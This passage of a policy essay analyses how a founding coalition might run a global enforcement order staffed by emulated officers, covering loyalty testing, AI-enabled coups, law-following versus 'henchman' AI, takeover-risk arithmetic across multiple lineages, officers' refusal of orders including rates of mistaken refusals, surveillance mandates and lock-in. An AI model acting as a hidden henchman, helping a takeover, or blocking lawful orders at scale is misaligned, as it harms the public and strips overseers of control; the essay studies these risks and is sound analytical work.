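Openness also helps criminals. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses and help perfect attacks that would then work on a whole clan of copies. A smuggler with a stolen template could test bribes on copies until one worked. Outsiders would therefore have to send their tests to a sealed facility and trust the results it returned.

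Open testing can rule candidates out, but somebody still has to choose among those who pass. People outside the coalition would probably do best to elect several lineages of their own, or choose them by lot, after tests that anyone can contribute to. The coalition would decide whether to adopt this arrangement, and it would give up more under it than under any of the others.

### Loyalty to a person, a text or a procedure

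An officer may be loyal to a president, to the charter under which the president governs, or to the elections and courts that decide who is president. On most days nobody could tell which, but the difference shows when a president loses an election, alleges fraud and orders the officers to seal the ballot boxes. The charter makes the president commander of the force, and the court rules that she has lost. An officer loyal to her seals the boxes. An officer loyal to the charter has to work out who counts as president, and one loyal to the elections and courts obeys the court. Testers who never stage this sort of conflict will not know which of these loyalties the officer they chose has.

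Loyalty to a person is the most obvious danger. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) considers AI staff who are "singularly loyal" to one leader or a small group, and describes how an institution could end up with such staff without anyone plotting a coup. In one invented scenario, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. In another, a popular president insists that government systems put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let him go ahead. A leader's demand for obedience sounds reasonable because leaders do have legitimate authority.

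A founding coalition could choose a template in the same hurry. Unlike these robots, an emulated officer begins as an adult with a conscience, but testers could look for someone whose conscience consists mainly of devotion to their leader. Forethought's coup report points out that a ruler with loyal artificial staff could replace even the supporters who had helped him to power. Every member of a coalition therefore has a selfish reason to reject officers loyal to any one of the others.

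A text outlasts rulers and everyone can read it, but somebody has to apply it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman co-wrote, suggests that an institution could store its goals as one or more minds, either emulated people or an AI. Officials would start these minds afresh to interpret the goals whenever a case was unclear. Enforcers could try to understand the institution's goals for themselves or simply do what the interpreters want. Loyalty to the interpreters is easier to test, and an officer who has it will ask for guidance in unfamiliar situations.

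Yet an officer who always defers to an interpreter is again loyal to a person, so the choice of interpreter matters as much as the choice of officer. The authors acknowledge that a central source is a single point of failure and suggest having several that settle their disagreements first. They would also give copies of the same judge the evidence in different orders, to see whether the order changed the verdict. This could expose an arbitrary ruling, but not an injustice in the text itself.

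Loyalty to a procedure suits a benign singleton best, because the people it governs can then change whom the officers obey. But a court and a parliament may each claim the final word, so the rules must rank them before a dispute starts. A majority can also vote for something monstrous, and an officer loyal only to the procedure would carry it out, so officers must also be willing to refuse some orders regardless of the vote.

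### Officers who can refuse

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes jobs such as government should be loyal only within the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the person they serve. An effective henchman is hard to spot. *Law-Following AI* compares it to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because a speeding ticket might lead to a search. A template with a henchman's character could perform ordinary duties blamelessly for years. To expose it, testers would have to give it a chance to commit a crime that would help its master and that nobody seemed likely to discover.

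In one of the hypothetical cases in a Lawfare article, a president who is struggling in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order. The article quotes Jack Goldsmith's remark that the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates is a very powerful check on executive officials, and adds that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment.

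An emulated officer could fear punishment, but resets would take away most of her reason to. By the time a court met, the copy who had obeyed the order would be gone, along with her memory of receiving it, and her replacement would have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that punishment might have to target the goals of a group of copies, or the people who created it. That could deter a founder unless he controlled the courts, in which case the only protection left would be an officer who refused the order.

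A benign singleton needs officers who will at least refuse to obey a president who has lost office. It's harder to say how much further refusal should go. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, ask whether future military robots should refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful, and even orders that appear immoral. If officers may refuse orders because they seem immoral, they can refuse lawful ones, and when every officer is a copy of the same person, that person's moral judgment can block any lawful order.

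Refusal also makes a force less reliable, and mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that a force receives a million orders a day, of which 100 are unlawful. If its officers refuse 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones, they will correctly refuse 99 orders and wrongly refuse about 1,000. Human officers make different mistakes from one another, so a commander can usually find someone else to carry out a lawful order. A commander whose officers all came from one lineage would probably hear the same objection from each of them. Shared judgement can also lead them all to accept an unlawful order. Forethought's coup report warns that military leaders might craft justifications that persuade AI systems to support a coup, and an argument that fooled one copy would be likely to fool the rest.

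*Law-Following AI* reduces the harm from mistaken refusals by letting agents run some legal risk, and by giving more weight to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law than to niche rules. It also notes that agents would become much less efficient if they had to consult a human lawyer about every legal question. A singleton could reduce the harm further by restricting what an officer may do when she refuses an order. She would decline to act and report the order to a court, but she would not arrest the minister. An officer from another lineage would then review the order. A mistaken refusal would usually cause only a delay, and a lineage could still obstruct the government by refusing orders but could not take power that way alone.

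The coalition gains credibility in return. The forum post *Law-Following AI 3* observes that states and companies act only through agents, so others will hesitate to make an agreement with a party that can't show its agents will comply. If everyone knew that a state's officers would refuse an order to break a treaty, its rivals would have more reason to believe its promises.

All of this depends on the law being worth following. *Law-Following AI* argues for law-following agents partly on the grounds that democratically enacted laws are legitimate. In a captured singleton, officers who scrupulously followed the law would enforce whatever laws the captors had written.

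### How much several lineages help

A coalition that can't be sure that any template is loyal can choose several and require them to act together. Suppose each lineage of copies has a 0.1 probability of being disloyal, independently of the others. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. With one lineage, the risk of a takeover is 0.1.

With three lineages, if any two can control the force between them, a takeover requires at least two to be disloyal:

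3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If all three lineages have to cooperate, the risk is 0.1³, or 0.001. But each lineage can then block the other two, and the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. This can be serious, because a disloyal lineage might block the eviction of a president who had lost an election. If any two lineages can act, a single one cannot block them, so the risk of obstruction is also 0.028.

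These figures assume that disloyal lineages would work together. Those with different secret masters might not, so 0.028 is probably too high for lineages that really are independent.

They may not be independent, though. One company might scan all the candidates, or one committee might write all the tests. Suppose there is an additional 0.05 chance that somebody has corrupted this shared process and made every lineage disloyal to the same master. If all *n* lineages must cooperate, the takeover risk becomes:

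R = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

For three lineages this is 0.05095. For ten it is just above 0.05, and it never falls below 0.05 however many lineages the coalition adds. The chance that at least one of ten lineages is disloyal, even without shared corruption, is about 0.65.

| Arrangement | Takeover risk | Obstruction risk | Takeover risk with shared corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lineage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
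| Three lineages, any two can act | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Three lineages, all must act | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.051 |

A coalition with three lineages will usually gain more by selecting them through separate processes than by adding a fourth. If this cut the chance of shared corruption from 0.05 to 0.01, the risk with three lineages that must all cooperate would fall to about 0.011. Adding lineages alone could not reduce it that far. Forethought's coup report similarly recommends that governments use AI from several independent projects to develop military AI, because systems designed mostly by one project's AI could share vulnerabilities that would let an attacker compromise most of them.

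Separate selection is hardest for the weaker members of a coalition, who may lack the skill to examine a template that a stronger member has prepared. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The less expert party could design the bot and the more expert one inspect it, so that the party better at hiding things has no chance to do so. This works only if the less expert party can design a good enough bot. Choosing a person takes less technical skill than designing a mind, so the method might work better for templates, if the weaker party also controls the scanner.

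### The consent of the scanned person and her copies

Recruiters can explain the terms to a candidate before they scan her, and she can refuse. If she agrees, she has a personal stake in what follows, because testers will be able to search her memories and citizens everywhere will associate her face with the police.

But her copies will do the work, and each will wake up remembering that she agreed to it. The kind of advance agreement Hanson described in his Overcoming Bias post seems about as binding as a promise made yesterday when a copy started an hour ago on the job her original accepted. The agreement is much less convincing if the original agreed to inspect weapons laboratories and the coalition sends her copies to break strikes, or if the coalition is still running them three centuries later in a world she never imagined. The coalition could ask for consent again by letting each new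 copy read her assignment and decline it if she wishes.

Bostrom and Shulman think that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they think consent does not reliably protect it. Somebody may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant individual may copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass because employers want compliance.

Without tampering with anyone's mind, recruiters for an emulated police force could find someone who will accept weekly deletion, no pay and no vote. In a population of eight billion, about 8,000 people have any given one-in-a-million trait. If recruiters keep looking until someone agrees, her agreement doesn't show that the terms are fair. Bostrom and Shulman add that creators should try to avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if that mind would approve of its own creation.

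### Does the order wrong its own officers?

*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that frequent resets, along with some kinds of testing, would have "severe ethical problems if applied to human minds". An emulation is as close to a human mind as software could be. The emulated officers are also among the people the singleton governs, so a singleton that seriously wrongs them is not benign.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma. The company that makes her puts her in false situations to find out what she values, lets her believe she has escaped, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. They list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including destruction, deception, surveillance, confinement and disenfranchisement.

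Emma's makers build her by trial and error from thousands of people's brain scans, and she passes through stages that resemble dreaming or psychosis. Copying each of Shulman's officers from one healthy adult would avoid this. But testing the officers with staged bribes would still deceive them, and inspecting their running software would be surveillance of a kind that no human employee has ever undergone. Bradley and Saad also count stunting someone's development as a wrong, and resetting an officer prevents it from growing beyond the person who was scanned.

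Although some people doubt that an emulation would be conscious, Bradley and Saad suggest that it would be reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent probability to Emma's being conscious and having moral interests, and argue that even 1 per cent would be enough to require a justification. A force of a million officers on weekly resets would delete 52 million copies a year. If there were a 1 per cent chance that each deletion destroyed a person, the expected toll would be 520,000 people a year.

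Shulman replies that, on a broad view of personal identity, a deleted officer has only lost some memories. This is more persuasive when resets are frequent, because each one erases less. But if every deletion kills somebody, frequent resets are worse, and switching from weekly to daily resets would raise deaths from 52 million to 365 million a year. A coalition that doesn't know which view is right can't find an interval that is better on both views.

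Shulman also suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. But commanders normally send soldiers into danger without scheduling their deaths. A reset also removes an officer for values she might come to hold. Bradley and Saad liken destroying an emulation who poses no immediate threat to assassinating innocent scientists because somebody could misuse their skills.

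The coalition might try to make up for the harm by giving its officers very pleasant lives. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he could not justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once supported a large pay rise for her. A benefit to one copy also cannot make up for a wrong to another, and the copies who fail in testing never get the pleasant lives.

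Another defence is that mistreating officers is a lesser evil than war or extinction. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such claims because people have excused so many atrocities the same way. In their example, a company says it must mistreat Emma because less ethical rivals would otherwise get ahead. Bradley and Saad object that if every company reasons like this, the companies together create the race they fear. A founding coalition might have a better case during a real arms race, but once it has set up a singleton, it has no rivals left and can no longer use competition as an excuse.

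A more radical answer is to choose officers who want this life. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive joyfully into the Sun to collect data. Bradley and Saad argue that such a creature might lack self-respect, and that its makers should let it reflect on its values and perhaps change them. A scanned volunteer has at least formed her values in an ordinary life, but she still has a claim to go on reflecting on them, which is hard to reconcile with regular resets.

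The conflict eases if the coalition retires its officers instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that society can compensate them once intense safety measures are no longer needed. An officer could be stored at the end of her week and later wake as a private citizen, free to change her mind because she no longer has weapons or authority. Storage would also preserve any secrets she had learned on duty, so the coalition would have to keep her there until those secrets were out of date.

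Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. Backups reduce the risk of wrongful destruction by creating more minds, and somebody has to decide when to make them and what finally happens to them. The numbers support this doubt because, at 52 million retirements a year, the store would hold more than ten billion people after two centuries, each with a claim to a life. The coalition could cut retirements to a million a year by keeping officers on duty for a year instead of a week, but it would then have to accept a year's drift from the template it had tested.

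## What the enforcers may and may not enforce

How many officers a coalition has to create, and how many it later has to delete or retire, depends on their mandate, the list of things they may prevent or compel. The shortest mandate anyone has proposed is to prevent catastrophes, which would suit the almost invisible kind of singleton that Bostrom described. Preventing a catastrophe can take a great deal of policing, so such an order may be harder to live under and easier to abuse than it sounds.

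### The case for preventing only catastrophes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

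His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half for over a decade.

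Leaving this condition would require two capacities the world now lacks. The first is preventive policing that would stop almost every attempt at mass destruction before it succeeded, including attempts by people whom no punishment deters. The second is global governance that would make states cooperate even when they had strong reasons not to. If two states could each destroy the other by striking first, perfect policing inside both would not protect them, and they would need an authority above them. A singleton with tested officers in every country could have both capacities.

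Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says other considerations could outweigh the reason it gives for stronger policing. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is only partly reassuring, because Bostrom thinks halving their number might cut the danger from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing user or a hundred thousand to devastate the world, so he spreads his uncertainty fairly evenly across powers of ten. Halving the number of willing users reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, powers of ten. If the uncertainty spans between three and six powers of ten, the danger falls by between 0.3/3 and 0.3/6, which gives figures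 like 10 and 5 per cent.

### Limits on ends, means and duration

A mandate can limit the officers' purpose, the means they may use, and how long their authority lasts. A coalition could, for example, authorize its officers only to prevent engineered plagues, forbid them to enter a home without a court's permission, and disband them after fifty years. Each limit can exist without the others, so officers who may only prevent plagues but may use any means to do so can still search every house on Earth every night.

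Bostrom's argument supports policing only against acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, and he mentions more than 99 per cent. The supermajority has to include powerful people as well as the general public, so a mandate written this way might not cover a weapons programme that a few powerful founders wanted to keep.

Bostrom's argument sets almost no limit on the means of preventing devastation, which he says need not all be fully legitimate. For his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency, and a captured singleton could meet that standard.

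### Why a narrow end can mean watching everyone

Some dangerous technologies have a bottleneck. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. The officers could then prevent many engineered plagues by watching those companies and certain laboratories, and most people would never meet an officer.

A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would need no material that enforcers could easily restrict. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Officers can't find those people without watching everyone.

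Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and software interprets the recordings from its cameras and microphones as they arrive. When something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and may question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

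Forethought considers assigning one loyal AI to watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match its estimate for a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, roughly 600 times Bostrom's figure. Forethought cites past falls in the price of computing of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the price would fall to Bostrom's figure in 11 to 36 years. But chips are approaching physical limits, and an emulated officer might need more computing power than an AI of similar ability.

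Even very accurate surveillance would harm many innocent people. If it caught all 8,000 would-be bombers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every bomber. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Only a limit on the means enforcers may use would protect these innocent people, and the public would be least willing to keep that limit when it was needed.

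A catastrophe-only mandate also can't exempt states that object to it. Bostrom says that if a single release of a virus could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unmonitored. A state that refused because its constitution guaranteed privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, however well it governed otherwise.

He suggests that a government could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused, which would save time in an emergency that might come with only hours or days of warning. But he concedes that "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way. Copied officers would reduce the need to keep a large force on duty in quiet times, because a coalition could store a template and start a million officers the day it needed them. The cameras would still have to be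 in place, and anyone who stole the template and had enough computers could start the same million officers.

### How a narrow mandate could widen by itself

So far the mandate has stayed narrow, however intrusive the methods. But officers who sincerely wanted only to prevent catastrophes might still conclude that they had to do much more:

1. The enforcement body must prevent catastrophes.
2. It can do so only while nobody is strong enough to defy it.
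3. So it must stop anyone else from becoming that strong.
4. Any organised opposition might become that strong.
5. So it must suppress organised opposition.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* contains a practical version of the first three steps. It describes what an institution with uncontested military and economic power would have to prevent to keep that power. The institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar economic or military strength. It would also have to stop them from settling parts of space beyond its reach, because the settlers might eventually become powerful enough to threaten it.

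Only the ban on weapons follows directly from a mandate to prevent catastrophes. The other two prohibitions protect the institution itself, and they could affect people who have no interest in weapons, such as the members of a very large trading league or a religious group that wants its own planet.

Forethought adds two things an institution might have to suppress, though it thinks the institution could probably avoid suppressing either. The first is some technologies, such as forms of AI better than its own. The second is some ideas, if hearing certain arguments would make its artificial staff disloyal. Emulated officers seem more vulnerable to arguments than the AI systems Forethought has in mind, because people change their minds when they hear a good case. But a coalition that resets its officers has less reason to suppress arguments, since it can reset any officer who is persuaded.

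### Where the argument can be blocked

In step 4, the opposition only *might* become strong enough. Whether that matters depends on how the coalition words the mandate. Suppose a political movement has one chance in a million of turning into an armed rival. Officers whose job is to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible have a reason to break it up, while those whose job is to stop particular acts, such as enriching uranium, have no reason to intervene until somebody in the movement commits one.

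A list of forbidden acts is therefore much safer than an instruction to reduce risk. Such a list works less well when a weapon is easy to make. If somebody can build a bomb in an afternoon, the officers have to step in during the preparations, which may consist of buying a battery. The officers would then have to guess what the buyer meant to do, and her membership of an opposition party might be used as evidence.

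A more basic objection to step 2 is that preventing catastrophes requires that nobody be able to defy the ban on weapons, but not that the same people stay in office. Forethought notes that an institution could probably prevent revolutions while letting the population change the system by voting.

Suppose a party with 400 million members, its own newspapers and plenty of money wants to replace every official in the singleton. The officers let it campaign, and they inspect its buildings for weapons only as often as they inspect everyone else's. When it wins, they escort the old ministers out and enforce the same ban under the new ones. At no point does preventing a catastrophe require anyone to suppress the party, even though it is powerful and hostile to the government.

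It is harder to say what the officers should do if the party wants to repeal the ban itself. If they stop the party, they put preventing catastrophes above the voters' right to change the rules. If they let it win, they may allow a catastrophe. A coalition could make the ban harder to amend than an ordinary law, which would reduce the danger without removing it. Nobody can guarantee both that a ban will last forever and that the people under it can always repeal it, so a benign singleton has to accept some risk of the catastrophes it exists to prevent. Bostrom demands "virtually perfect reliability" in the case of a deadly virus, which allows very little such risk.

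An enforcement body's strength also weakens step 4, because a more powerful body has less reason to fear a demonstration. The institution that Forethought describes would rely on loyal artificial staff for everything it needed to survive, so strikes and protests couldn't bring it down. But its opponents would be safe only as long as the officers reasoned well and wanted nothing more, and republicans would still call this domination.

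Economic rivals are harder for a singleton to tolerate in a world of emulations because a computer running accountants can switch to running soldiers within hours. In a human economy, a company would need years to raise an army, and inspectors would see the recruits. A company with ten million computers and a stolen template of a soldier might need a day. The singleton could cap the size of companies, or let them grow and inspect what their computers were running. Either policy would interfere heavily with the economy, and inspecting the computers would also mean monitoring the emulated people who live in them.

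### Copying as a catastrophe

Shulman says an enforcement body could, among other things, limit the reproduction of emulations for everyone's safety. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could avoid terrible evolutionary outcomes by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", which means changing which traits lead a mind to leave more copies. It might tax copying, license it, or pay for extra copies of minds that do something besides work. Unrestricted copying could otherwise produce a world of poor, joyless workers.

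This outcome does not clearly meet the threshold for devastation in the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. World GDP would probably rise with many more workers. Whether 15 per cent of the population would die depends on whether deleting a copy that can't pay its costs counts as a death. Bostrom also mentions an existential version of the hypothesis, which covers the permanent blighting of humanity's potential for realising value. A world of joyless workers could count as a catastrophe under that version, but people disagree far more about which lives are worth living than about whether a plague is bad.

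Copying also fails Bostrom's test for preventive policing. More than 99 per cent of people may condemn the destruction of a city, but many emulations would want to copy themselves, for much the same reasons that people now want children or extra help. The better argument for restricting copying is that everyone might gain if everyone limited it.

Bostrom puts global warming in this second category. He says policing it doesn't require constant surveillance because emissions build up slowly and it does little harm if a few polluters escape. Copies of an emulation build up much faster. If one unlicensed emulation escaped notice and its copies doubled every day, there would be more than a billion after thirty days. The copies would run out of computers long before then, so officers would have most success by controlling hardware. But hardware is everywhere, and officers would have to inspect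 a machine's computations to tell whether it was running a weather forecast or a person.

They would also need rules for cases that come up every day. An emulation might save a backup before a dangerous journey, or start a copy to finish a report and delete it an hour later. Two copies who had been apart for a year might each claim to be the licensed one. Someone might run only the parts of her mind that are good at chess. Unlike a ban on nuclear weapons, a limit on copying would require an official ruling on each of these cases, and some rulings would decide who is allowed to exist.

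A less intrusive rule would require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. If each copy must start with capital K and all the capital in the world is W, the population N can never exceed W/K:

N ≤ W/K

Population could then grow no faster than wealth, and the officers would mostly inspect accounts rather than minds, though they would still have to look for undeclared copies. The rule wouldn't stop a gradual shift toward minds that do nothing but work, since those minds would save the most and could afford the most copies. A singleton that wanted to prevent that would have to favour some personalities over others. How far the mandate reaches into private life therefore depends on whether it is meant to prevent destitution or to preserve a particular idea of a good life.

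If each emulation has a vote, whoever issues copying licences can also enlarge one side of the electorate and shrink the other, which control of weapons does not allow. The enforcement body would also need an exemption from its own rule, because it relies on copies. A coalition that wanted to prevent catastrophes and remain correctable would do well to have another body issue the licences, or to issue them by a fixed formula that no official could adjust.

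### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, drew up a mandate for a temporary guardian of the planet. It would be an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive number of robots. It would protect humanity while people worked out how to create far more intelligent machines safely. Goertzel calls the idea odious but suspects that the alternatives are worse.

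The Nanny would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its instructions.

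This mandate limits ends, means and duration, but the limit on ends is loose. Abolishing scarcity is a much larger job than preventing catastrophes, and the duty to block threatening technologies grows with every other duty on the list. Even a technology that isn't a weapon, such as strong encryption, might count as a threat to all the Nanny's goals because it would hinder surveillance. The mandate thus includes the widening argument from the start, but applies it to technologies rather than political parties.

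The limit on means depends on the Nanny's prediction of whether a strong majority would object if they knew what it was doing. It does not have to ask anybody before it acts, and as Goertzel words the rule, it could act secretly whenever it expected no such majority to object. The rule does not protect a minority of 30 per cent, however strongly its members feel.

The handover date is the most original part of the proposal. People can easily check whether a guardian has left on time, and the guardian can't extend its term by claiming that the world is still dangerous. But a fixed date can turn out to be too late or too early. Goertzel accepts that if people found a safe way forward after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had found none after 200 years, he suggests, they might launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. His later article *Should Humanity Build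 a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a version that holds back superhuman AI forever. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* mentions the option of ending the delay once certain conditions are met, though somebody would then have to decide whether they had been.

The handover could also conflict with the duty to block threatening technology. Somebody has to develop the more intelligent AI that will take over, but for most of the 200 years such an AI would be among the greatest threats to the Nanny's control. The Nanny would have to let researchers come close to finishing its successor while preventing them from switching it on. Goertzel's mandate does not specify how the Nanny would recognise the right moment to stop them, or who would choose between rival successors.

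GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's suggestion that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. If so, building the Nanny first would gain little time. Emulated officers partly avoid this objection because nobody has to program their values. But Goertzel says that an AI built by closely copying the human brain might be harder to turn into a Nanny, since its designers might understand it poorly. He also dismisses the worry that power would corrupt the Nanny, saying that power's tendency to corrupt is a fact about human psychology, but this reply doesn't apply to a coalition whose officers have human psychology.

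Resets might make it easier for emulated enforcers to hand over power on the agreed date. After 200 years of rule, a human police force would consist of people who had never known anything else, but an emulated officer reset to the founding template would remember promising to leave as if she had done it the week before.

### Rising majorities for emergency powers

A single handover date can't control powers that a government needs at unpredictable times. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to control such powers. After a major attack, the executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then approve a state of emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the next two months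 would require 70 per cent, and every extension after that would require 80 per cent.

The rule makes an emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. By the last stage, slightly more than 20 per cent of the legislators can end it. A permanent minority that held 30 per cent of the seats and voted together could stop any emergency from lasting beyond about seven months. Ackerman would also give opposition parties special access to information about how officials were using their powers. Innocent detainees would receive compensation, and nobody could be held beyond 45 or 60 days without a hearing on the evidence.

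In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object that Ackerman limits how long emergency powers last without settling what they are. He often writes as if the main power were detaining people without the usual evidence, but elsewhere he seems to allow an open-ended list. In the terms used here, his proposal limits duration strongly but means only weakly.

They also think that having an official emergency procedure would encourage governments to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people at a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that this wasn't an emergency. And if attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, the country would spend a tenth of its time under powers meant to be exceptional.

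Tribe and Gudridge's objection that matters most for a catastrophe-only mandate is that the most useful precautions are often dull, permanent and limited, such as collecting and translating information. They argue that Ackerman's scheme grants sweeping powers for a few months, when the country may need modest powers that never lapse. Inspections for weapons of mass destruction can't lapse after two months because 21 per cent of a parliament votes against renewing them. Ackerman also allows a state of emergency only after an actual attack, and the kind of attack that Bostrom fears might leave no parliament to vote on it.

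A singleton could answer much of this objection by dividing the mandate. Its officers would have permanent authority to inspect for a short list of weapons, using methods the mandate spelled out. Anything further, such as detention on suspicion or searches of private homes, would need a vote of the legislature, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last. Officers who came to believe that an opposition party was about to become a dangerous rival would have to persuade a growing share of legislators, eventually including some of the party's allies.

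South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of Ackerman's rule. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A simple majority is enough for the first extension, and later ones need 60 per cent. This rising threshold restrains a government only if it has no easier way to get similar powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government declared a national state of disaster instead of a state of emergency, under an ordinary law that let a minister extend it one month at a time. It lasted just over two years.

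Copied officers would create a further problem that Ackerman had no reason to consider. Suppose the coalition updates its template during an emergency, while the officers are still shaken by an attack and used to breaking down doors. The extra powers lapse when the vote to renew the emergency fails, but each officer who is reset to the new template starts work as if the attack had happened last week. To avoid this, the coalition would have to restore a pre-attack template and lose whatever its officers had learned from the attack.

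## How the rules can be changed

A vote to end an emergency or change any other rule does not change the officers who enforce it. A human police force usually catches up with the law because its officers read the news, argue at home and eventually retire. Emulated officers don't age, and the resets that Shulman proposed to prevent ideological drift erase the effects of a good argument as well as those of a bribe. A parliament that wants to change the law therefore also has to change the template from which the officers are copied, or at least what each new copy learns when she starts work.

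### Why old regimes did not last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes how past governments lost power. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Others had richer neighbours, whose example made Soviet party members lose faith in their own system, according to the economist Bryan Caplan. Leaders died and their successors had different ideas. New technologies such as the printing press helped new beliefs to spread. Sometimes the army joined a revolt or did nothing to stop it.

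A singleton faces no foreign armies or richer neighbours. It's less clear how much difference the end of ageing would make. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for some other reason before old age removes them, and having no disloyal soldiers would do more to keep a ruler in power than not ageing.

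On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, opened the gate to a crowd after hours of telephoning superiors who gave him no usable orders. A weekly reset would not have prevented this, since he changed his mind in a single evening. But a replacement started from last week's template would have been ready to close the gate again, and reformers would have had to persuade the guards again after every reset.

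Emulated enforcement makes lock-in easier. Forethought calls a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before some moment and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines lock-in as key features of the world becoming almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids that definition because it is hard to say what someone "can" change if her makers created her not to want to change it.

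Forethought admits a drawback of its definition of lock-in, which covers both a rash founder who freezes her first guess and a thoughtful society that has settled its views but would still listen to an objection. Two world orders might each be 99 per cent likely to ban slavery in a thousand years' time, one because the voters would never repeal the ban and the other because the officers would never let them. Both bans are locked in under this definition, but only the first order is correctable.

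Lock-in can also happen gradually, without anyone ever voting for permanence. A dominant institution could invest in a few decades of stability, then use those decades to learn how to last for centuries.

### From the vote to the officer

A founding law might require a permit for any gathering of more than fifty people, and voters might repeal it thirty years later. If the enforcement body then starts a million officers from a template it saved before the repeal, every one of them will remember the permit law and will have practised breaking up crowds.

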